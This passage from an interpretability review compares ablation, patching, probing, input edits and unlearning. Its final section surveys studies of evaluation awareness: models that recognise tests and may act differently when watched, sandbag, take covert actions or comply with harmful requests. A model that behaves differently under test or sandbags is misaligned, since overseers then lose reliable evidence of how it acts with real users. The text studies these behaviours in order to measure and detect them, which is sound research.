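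$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Mistral, the fitted intercept is −0.393 and the slope is −0.398. Its contribution is −0.79 in the clean run, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and about zero when the signal is inverted. An experimenter who saw only the first two values might conclude that the neuron had compensated for 0.4 of the loss, when it was only opposing the verdict less strongly.

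They tested 81 downstream directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The last column gives the share of the variance that the lines explained at those two doses.

| Model | Directions | Counterweights | Relays | No reliable slope | Held-out R² |
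|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope. However, the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted them better than the line did. The results therefore support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. The fits also use averages over roughly 500 statement pairs per model, and averaging can make abrupt switches at different doses look like a gradual slope.

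The size of a slope can be partly predicted without running the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes in with the directions each downstream unit reads. Closer alignment went with steeper slopes in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. Alignment doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also predicts a direction's effect in the clean run about as well as it predicts the slope, so its correlation with the slope isn't specific evidence for the straight-line law.

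On the IOI task, they varied the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The slope of L10H7 was −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled L10H7.

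The law holds only within the natural range of the signal. Beyond full inversion, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Apart from the IOI test, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The large share of counterweights may also reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. They also acknowledge that some components may have almost no link to the core in the clean run and become active only after an ablation.

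### Redundancy, compensation or opposition

A small ablation effect has at least three possible explanations. With redundancy, the remaining components were already enough, as in the three-carrier toy model, and don't need to change. With active compensation, another component takes over work that it was not doing before. With standing opposition, a component that was working against the removed one stops doing so. In their simplest forms, they predict different results:

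| Measurement on the other components | Redundancy | Active compensation | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | supports the answer | little or none | opposes the answer |
| Freeze them after the ablation | no further loss | further loss | further loss |
| Weaken the removed signal gradually | no response | response begins at a threshold | response in proportion |
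| Remove them too | lose their original support | lose the new support | little or no further loss |

Freezing separates redundancy from the other two, and gradual weakening tests whether a component switches on or was already responding. The last row follows from the erasure example, in which removing both components lowers the logit by $0.3x$, the same amount as removing the first alone.

The backup name movers don't fit neatly into any one column. Freezing them causes a further loss, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that the connection is active before any ablation.

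But in the intact model, the backups as a group add 0.57 to the logit difference, so they support the answer rather than oppose it. Removing them along with the name movers also raised the loss from 0.28 to 1.30, far more than the release of an opposing signal would explain. Five of the seven IOI heads that follow the law are backups, and Ahmad and colleagues class them as counterweights because their slopes are negative. However, a negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, not that its contribution was negative to begin with. Constant opposition describes L10H7 better than it describes the backups, which seem to compensate gradually through a connection that is always active.

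### Damage from any disturbance of the same size

Ablation effects also depend on how sensitive the network is where the intervention is made, regardless of what the component computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. They replaced each block's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on 50,000 images. As a control, they shuffled the values in the change this made to the output, then added the shuffled change at the same place. This kept the size of the change but broke its link to what the block had computed.

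In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The test can detect a difference, since removing a block from DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did. But MambaVision's losses are small, which leaves less room for such a gap. Relative to the total accuracy loss, the blocks' content mattered about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

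Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest model together lowered its performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. When Kousar and Zia applied shuffled disturbances of the same size, the combined loss was only 2.5 times the sum of the individual losses, even with the alignment between the disturbances preserved. The blocks therefore carry information together that removing one at a time doesn't reveal. Either redundancy or repair could produce this pattern, and telling them apart would require freezing the remaining blocks at their original outputs.

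## When do input changes and internal changes give different explanations?

Suppose an image classifier recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them. An experimenter can replace the water with land in the photograph, or replace only the activations at the positions that show water. Editing the photograph changes everything the network computes from the background. It also changes whatever else differs between the two photographs, such as reflections or the outline of the bird's legs. Editing the activations changes only some of the network's information about the background.

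When an input edit changes the answer, the cause may therefore be something that accompanies the edited feature rather than the feature itself. An internal edit avoids much of this problem, but if it has no effect, the feature may still affect the answer through another carrier, as in the three-carrier toy model.

### Visual cues that spread through the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared the two kinds of edit layer by layer. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches a land or water background, and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. For each photograph $x$ they made a version $x'$ without the cue, and kept the pair only if removing the cue clearly lowered the logit of the class the network had predicted. They then ran the original photograph and, at one layer, replaced the activations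 at the cue's location with those from the run on $x'$. They scored the replacement at layer $l$ by

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the originally predicted class and $z_l$ is its value after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the internal edit had the same effect as removing the cue from the photograph, and 0 means that it had none.

The score was high in the early layers. In 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, it later fell below a threshold and stayed there over several layers, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. Lock-in began at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The experimenters leave the cue in the photograph throughout this test and remove only its trace at its original location, by which time other locations also carry the information. Wang and Lu nevertheless describe the classifiers as still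 using cues after their removal.

A reader who saw only the result from a late layer would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the background. The input result shows that the background matters, but not at which layers editing its activations still helps, so a reader relying on it alone might try to correct the classifier at too late a layer. The best layer for a correction came before lock-in in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases.

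One of the two networks is a vision transformer, which normally computes its answer from a separate global token. The experiment didn't replace that token, so replacing image tokens after the last layer can't change the answer. Some lock-in is therefore unavoidable in this network, and the informative result is how early it begins.

An internal edit can also change the answer when the corresponding input edit would do nothing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes. One image contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the square, in the same place. Copying the square's pixels from the first image to the second would change nothing, because the pixels are identical. But copying the square's activation from a middle layer changed the count from 1 to 2, because by that layer the square's token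 carried information about the rectangle.

Wang and Lu also compared editing the photograph with a trained correction inside the network. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the classifier's worst group of images rose from 75.8% to 85.7% with photograph editing and to 93.8% with the internal correction. Editing the photograph also lowered accuracy on images with a helpful background from 98.1% to 93.0%, while the internal correction lowered it only to 97.2%. They infer that removing a cue from the input is not equivalent to resetting its influence inside the network.

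However, the image edit may have been imperfect. The measure of remaining influence compares each prediction with the prediction on the cue-free reference image, so an edit that reproduced this image would score 0, but the edit used scored 0.36. The internal correction also had an advantage because it was trained on the cue-free predictions.

### Decodable and used information

A probe has a weakness similar to that of an input edit. A successful probe shows that something in the activations varies with the property of interest, but not that later layers use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions.

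In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and removed six linguistic properties from its last layer by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

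In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three of the properties with two gentler removal methods. The table combines the results of the two studies, and its last four columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
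|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | – | – |

Removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's performance, although the probe results alone suggested that BERT relies on it. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. When BERT had to predict a hidden word instead, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so BERT may use them slightly.

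The removal results can also mislead. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to eliminate grammatical relations, which explains why the random control was nearly as destructive. The gentler methods removed 41 directions, and removing 41 random ones had almost no effect. Grammatical relations therefore matter to BERT's predictions, but they account for a loss of 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

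Models trained on a task with a known solution allow a stricter test. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a single digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is

$$\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$$

so for $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$ the answer is 15. An obvious method is to calculate $B^D$, divide, round down and take the remainder. Three models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base. At the token that gives $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2 = 1.00$) and the quotient $N/B^D$ nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.96$). It looked as if the model calculated the quotient there and passed it on.

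To check this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from that token with what those positions would have read on another prompt. If the output positions were reading the quotient, a second prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but the model kept its original answer every time. When only $D$ differed, the model gave the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore get only the digit position from this token.

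This route doesn't carry out the step-by-step calculation that probe results alone would have suggested. The token does contain information about $N$ or $B$, although patching alone might have suggested that it contains none. Much of the information could be decoded before training, so a probe can succeed even if the model hasn't learned to calculate anything. The experiment doesn't show whether the output positions calculate a quotient themselves.

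Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar mismatch in models that complete sequences such as "([{}])". To close a bracket, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested (correlation 0.67) and how far apart they were in the nesting structure (0.35). Removing the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Removing two distance directions had no effect, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197. But blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

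They conclude that the models encode depth and distance without using them for prediction. One of their follow-up tests makes this doubtful. When they removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The first removal may have come too late, because they had found the directions in the output of the last layer, after the attention head had already located the bracket. Elazar and colleagues similarly suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When removing a feature has no effect, this is therefore better evidence that the model doesn't use the feature after that point than that it never uses it.

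Information can also be important but hard to decode. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), choosing directions by probe accuracy would have missed the one with the strongest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. That direction distinguished between two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

### Written reasoning in the context and in the weights

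Language models often write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Context-level tests change the prompt or the written reasoning, which the model reads as input when it answers. But the model still has the knowledge behind a step after that step is deleted from the text.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore edited the weights. They trained the model to make one step of its reasoning less likely, changing only one matrix in each MLP, and then asked it the question again without letting it write any reasoning. They counted the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one step changed the answer. For comparison, they had another model insert a mistake into one step of the text and checked whether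 the answer changed. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of chains that count as faithful, first when the step is unlearned and then when the text contains a mistake.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
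| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

A reader who saw only the inserted-mistake results for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge would judge 84% of its reasoning unfaithful, including many chains whose content the model's answer depends on. A reader who saw only the unlearning results for Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA would miss that the written text often changes the answer.

The two tests measure different kinds of dependence. A mistake in the text can leave the model's answer unchanged because its parameters still encode the right fact, or change the answer even if the model didn't originally need that step. The unlearning test measures whether the model's direct answer depends on the knowledge in a step, not whether the model uses the text it wrote. It covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, so it excludes problems where writing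 out the reasoning changes the answer.

General damage to the model could also change its answers, but the controls make this an unlikely explanation for most of the results. After unlearning, the models gave the same answers to 95% to 99% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because unlearning may fail or the model may have a second way to reach the same answer.

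The disagreement is larger for tests that add a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to prompts, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which could be right or wrong. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the usual test counted its chain of reasoning as unfaithful unless the chain mentioned the hint. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed this test, whatever the dataset or type of hint. They then applied the unlearning test to the failed chains. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could evaluate contained a step whose removal from the weights changed the answer.

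Someone who knew only the hint result might think that the reasoning had nothing to do with the answer, while someone who knew only the unlearning result might trust the reasoning as a full account without learning that it omitted the hint. Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as measuring whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

They also gave models the original question together with the reasoning the models had written under the professor's hint. This made the suggested answer more likely even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the text carried some of the hint's influence. But the models may have followed only the text's conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a closing line such as "The answer is X" confounds tests that corrupt written reasoning, and that controlling for this format changes which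 steps appear to matter.

Results at the two levels are related. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to score better on one test and measured the effect on others. Training on context-level tests improved the weight-level score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the weight-level test improved context-level scores in 47 of 55. But the examples that improved were mostly different. Of the 20 whose weight-level score rose most, only one to three were among the top 20 for any given context-level test. They also note that unlearning can test only knowledge that a model states, so it misses unstated influences, which the hint test is designed to find.

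### The case for input tests

An internal edit can put a network in a state that no input could cause, but an input edit can't, because the network computes every activation from the input. Darade and Thorat followed their ablations with patching partly because ablation can put a model in an unnatural state. Models in use also encounter new inputs, not edited activations, so the most direct way to find out whether a classifier will fail when waterbirds stand on land is to show it photographs of waterbirds on land. This test includes every route by which the background affects the answer, even those that nobody has located.

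This advantage depends on how realistic the edited input is. Wang and Lu had to discard image pairs with obvious editing artefacts, and mistakes inserted by another model may not resemble those a model makes in its own reasoning. Rewording a prompt can also change more than the experimenter intends. For example, telling a model it is being tested can also change the tone or apparent purpose of the task. To attribute the result to one feature, the experimenter then needs several differently worded edits, or an internal edit that leaves the wording unchanged.

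## What do the levels say about whether a model acts on the belief that it is being tested?

Developers test language models before release to predict how they will behave afterwards. If a model refuses harmful requests only because it recognises a test, its test results are poor evidence of how it will respond to real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Here "awareness" and "belief" refer to measurable differences in activations and outputs, and do not imply that the model is conscious.

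To show that a model acts on the belief that it is being tested, researchers must show both that it recognises the test and that this changes its behaviour. What the model writes about being tested is the easiest evidence to collect, but it can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without being asked 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so only 2.3% of the time. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6. They point out that when a model mentions tests less often, it could be recognising fewer of them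 or recognising them without saying so.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to distinguish tests from deployment and the propensity to do so as separate properties, and analyses both in four models. But asking a model whether it is being tested is also an intervention on the input. The answer shows what the model can work out in hindsight, which may be more than it had recognised while it was acting.

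### Telling a model that it is being tested

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to signal when it recognized a test, without saying so in words. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Finally, they used the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message, to tell the model that it belonged to the X100 family.

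They changed the model's situation either by adding a sentence about it to the system prompt or by steering the activations along the average difference between prompts that mention an AI evaluator and prompts that mention a real user. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker on harmful requests (HarmBench), exam questions (MMLU) and real users' conversations (WildChat).

| Change | HarmBench | MMLU | WildChat |
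|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 99.7 | 14.8 |
| Prompt says it is an evaluation | 94.3 | 99.9 | 62.1 |
| Prompt says it is deployment | 3.3 | 98.3 | 7.6 |
| Prompt says it is not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steering towards evaluation | 40.8 | 99.9 | 37.5 |
| Steering towards deployment | 0.2 | 90.6 | 0.9 |

Explicit statements about evaluation usually had larger effects than steering. The difference was greatest on MMLU, where saying that it was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but steering left it on 90.6% of answers. However, on all 14 benchmarks in the comparison, steering towards deployment lowered the marker rate more than saying "deployment" did. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model in deployment can still be under evaluation, so the statement doesn't rule evaluation out. They also chose a steering strength that didn't harm performance,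 and stronger steering might have had a larger effect, so the results don't show that prompts are generally more powerful than steering.

It also does not show that the prompt changed the model's judgement of its situation. The training documents had made the marker depend on whether the model was being evaluated, and the prompt stated whether it was, so the model could follow the rule just by reading the statement. Without a statement, the model relied mainly on whether the question looked like an exam question. Its marker was more common on prompts where the original model remarked on an exam-like question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where the original model suspected that the user meant to test it (−0.09). Those suspicions occur mostly on safety benchmarks, where recognising a test matters most, so the marker is a poor measure of recognition there. The marker also does not show whether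 recognising a test changes other behaviour, such as refusal.

An experimenter who tells an ordinary model that nobody is testing it can't assume that it will behave as if this were true. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether they were under evaluation or in deployment. Even when the system prompt said they were in deployment, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Adding text in the style of an AI researcher, rather than an ordinary user, raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points.

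### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also insert or delete remarks about testing in a model's reasoning before it answers. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that did this. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that these edits changed how often models took covert actions, and Baek and colleagues add that removing the awareness of testing reliably increased misbehaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), however, found that the edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

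These results need not conflict, because they concern different models and different behaviours. Hiding an action is only useful if someone might be watching, so covert actions may depend more on a model's belief that it is being tested than ordinary answers do. The effect may also depend on how the model writes about being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) divides written awareness into framings that affect behaviour differently, so an experiment that removes every mention of testing may combine effects that partly cancel out.

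A small effect also doesn't show whether the model acts on a belief it has not written down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports evidence that this happens in a model fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation. The paper splits the steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering along the first part made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in written mentions of the test. Further experiments suggested that writing about the test reinforces the change in behaviour.

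### Predicting mentions and causing them

Probing and steering lead to different conclusions even when they use the same direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a direction in each of six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts that mention either an evaluator or a real user. Used as a probe at the best layer, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Each model then answered 1,000 benchmark prompts three times, and another model scored how much awareness of being tested each answer showed, from 0 (none) to 3 (strategic adaptation). The rank correlation between the probe's score and the awareness score was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

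This looks like an almost complete mismatch, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, which limits how high the correlation could be. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers have a non-zero score, that all of these scores are equal, and that a perfect probe ranks these answers above all the others. The rank correlation is then approximately

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

That is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, which mentioned testing most often, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, which mentioned it least. A comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the highest correlation for random directions exceeded the highest for the probe.

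Yet adding the direction to the activations made the models produce more text about testing. The average awareness score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty answers. Steering away from evaluation barely changed the scores, which were already close to zero. Donnelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their marker. Steering with their direction changed the marker rate substantially, but when they used the same direction as a probe just before the model began to reason, its median AUROC was 0.485, no better than chance. A direction can therefore produce a sign of recognition without predicting when that sign will occur.

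A model's internal representation of being tested and how often it mentions being tested can also change at different points in training. In Olmo3-32B, the direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning (cosine similarity at least 0.998), but the share of answers with a non-zero awareness score rose from 3.4% at that stage to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. This share did not rise in Olmo3-7B.

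### Harmful compliance after internal edits

Researchers have to measure more than what a model says about tests to find out whether recognizing a test affects safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse at distinguishing test transcripts from deployment transcripts (AUROC fell by 0.123) and raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks by 7.5 percentage points. Steering with matched random vectors reproduced neither effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The steering direction could still affect refusal independently of awareness.

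Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that the same kind of edit can have opposite effects in different models. They call their method steering, but it changes the weights. They trained a probe to distinguish reasoning that mentions being tested from reasoning that does not, then found the 800 MLP neurons whose input weights were most aligned with the probe's direction $m$. They changed each neuron's input weights from $w$ to $w + \alpha m$, with a positive $\alpha$ to increase awareness and a negative one to suppress it. On an activation $x$, this changes the neuron's input by

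$$\alpha\, m^\top x$$

Unlike the push from a steering vector, this one therefore depends on how much of the direction is already present.

They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks. In each pair, one version named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model carried out, with real institutions before the slash and invented ones after it.

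| Model | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 / 69.7 | 28.8 / 53.0 | 56.3 / 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 / 37.5 | 41.8 / 68.0 | 22.2 / 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 / 20.8 | 9.3 / 15.4 | 27.5 / 40.2 |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, increasing test awareness raised compliance and suppressing it lowered compliance. This would make sense if the models took fewer precautions when they thought the consequences weren't real. Such models would behave worse in tests than in deployment, which is the opposite of the usual worry. In Qwen3, however, suppressing awareness roughly doubled compliance, and increasing awareness also raised compliance slightly.

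*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes the reverse pattern in Kimi-K2.5, where one steering strategy could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. In both models, behaviour moved in the same direction whether the intervention raised or lowered awareness, which a simple link between the belief and the behaviour cannot explain.

The edit to Qwen3 may have weakened refusal directly. The answers that supplied the probe's examples of unaware reasoning carried out the task 46.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the aware examples, so the probe may partly represent refusal. Abdelnabi and Salem also allowed an $\alpha$ up to five times larger for suppressing awareness than for increasing it, which gave suppression more scope for side effects. But the probe's examples for QwQ had a similar imbalance (38.8% and 16.4%), and suppression made that model comply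 less.

### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also suppressed awareness in QwQ-32B, but their intervention made the model refuse less. They ranked MLP neurons by how much each one's activation differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activation in the rest of the reasoning. The rate of stated awareness originally ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across several models and benchmarks. Fixing 5,000 neurons lowered it to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons had little effect.

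Feng and colleagues' results conflict with Abdelnabi and Salem's on whether suppressing QwQ's awareness of being tested makes it safer or less safe. The conflict could come from the intervention or from the tasks. Feng and colleagues fixed activations and measured refusals on two benchmarks, AgentHarm and SorryBench, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem edited weights and counted single calls to a tool.

To find out how their intervention reduced refusal, Feng and colleagues used a fixed set of SorryBench questions for which the model never mentioned testing, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Most of the 10.1-point drop can't be due to the removal of remarks about testing, because the model made none.

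They also ran a version that kept the neurons' effect on refusal, by projecting a direction associated with refusal, $\hat r$, out of the change that the intervention made to each MLP's output. Let $\rho_A$ be the refusal rate without intervention, $\rho_B$ the rate with the neurons fixed, and $\rho_C$ the rate with the neurons fixed but the output along $\hat r$ preserved. The total change is

$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

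The last term, the effect of changing the output along the refusal direction, accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall, depending on how many neurons they fixed. They divided the rest according to whether the model had originally mentioned a test. Cases with a mention accounted for only 4% to 10%, with confidence intervals that included zero, and the other cases accounted for the remaining 39% to 47%, which is an upper limit on the effect of unwritten awareness. These shares depend partly on the order of the steps because the effects interact, so changing only the output along $\hat r$ might give a different figure.

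The large share for the refusal direction has two possible explanations. The neurons may detect a test and push the model to refuse, which would mean the model acts on recognising the test, though not through its written reasoning. Or they may respond separately to test cues and to harmful content, so that fixing them removes some refusal whether or not the model recognises a test. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have selected neurons with several functions. When they fixed only 1,000 neurons on AgentHarm, stated awareness fell significantly but refusal stayed close to its original level, so stated awareness and refusal are at least partly separable.

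### Sycophancy and scheming

Even if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its motive is uncertain. A common worry is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals until it thinks it is safe to act on them. Baek and colleagues propose that the model might instead be sycophantic, behaving the way it thinks AI researchers want, even if that means appearing misaligned.

They compared the two explanations in GPT-OSS-20B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They chose features related to sycophancy (such as how others will rate an answer) and to scheming (such as the risk of being caught). Steering with the sycophancy features increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with the scheming features, so the result can't show which motive is responsible.

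Here, awareness means how accurately the model distinguished text in the style of AI researchers from text in the style of ordinary users. The model added type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, when it classified the text as a likely evaluation. The experiment therefore tested whether the model recognised evaluations, not whether it misbehaved. A comparison with random features would help show whether sycophancy and scheming are related to the effect.

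Changing the weights produced a similar result. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers significantly raised the awareness score in three of four models (p = 0.012 to 0.037) and had a weaker effect in the fourth (p = 0.089). The fine-tuning increased misalignment by less than 5 percentage points. Baek and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but the result would also fit models whose awareness has little influence on the measured behaviour.

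They also compared feature activations when the model believed its conversations might be used for training and when it believed they would not. The features for ratings differed most, averaging 0.07 (standard error 0.03) in the first case and 0.04 (standard error 0.02) in the second, while those for detection hardly differed. With standard errors this large, the result is weak evidence for sycophancy over scheming as the explanation.

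### Developers' own steering tests

The Opus 4.6 system card reports that steering to inhibit evaluation awareness nearly eliminated written mentions of testing in a contrived blackmail scenario. Anthropic then checked for unwritten awareness by applying an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. By this measure, steering substantially reduced the rate of unwritten awareness, but it remained fairly high.

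The absolute rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic counted a transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's description of even one token suggested it. If the oracle were wrong about 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, 64% of transcripts without awareness would still be counted as showing it. Donnelly and colleagues found that activation oracles predicted their marker poorly, with a median AUROC of 0.632 for the best version. The difference between steered and unsteered transcripts is more informative because Anthropic applied the same rule to both.

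Anthropic also inhibited awareness during two biology tasks from the LAB-Bench benchmark to check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Accuracy stayed about the same. This is some evidence against sandbagging on these tasks, but if steering left as much awareness as it did in the blackmail scenario, the model could still have recognised the test and sandbagged.

Reports on other Claude models vary. According to Baek and colleagues, suppressing awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased misbehaviour, although the model had seemed almost perfectly aligned in ordinary tests. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model wrote about being tested more than earlier models did and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but reports "only modest behavioral effects". Heidari and colleagues cite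 an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Conclusions that hold at more than one level

The best-supported conclusion is that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. They can make the distinction when asked, and probes can detect it in their activations. Either kind of evidence would be weaker alone, because asking can lead the model to consider a possibility it had ignored, and a probe may detect only the format of a benchmark. Both kinds of evidence also support the claim that models sometimes recognize a test without writing that they do, although nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often this happens.

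Interventions on reasoning, activations and weights can all change safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and the intervention. The figure of 4% to 10% for written awareness comes from one model and one benchmark. The evidence that sycophancy and scheming features are similar also comes from one model, in an experiment that did not measure misbehaviour.

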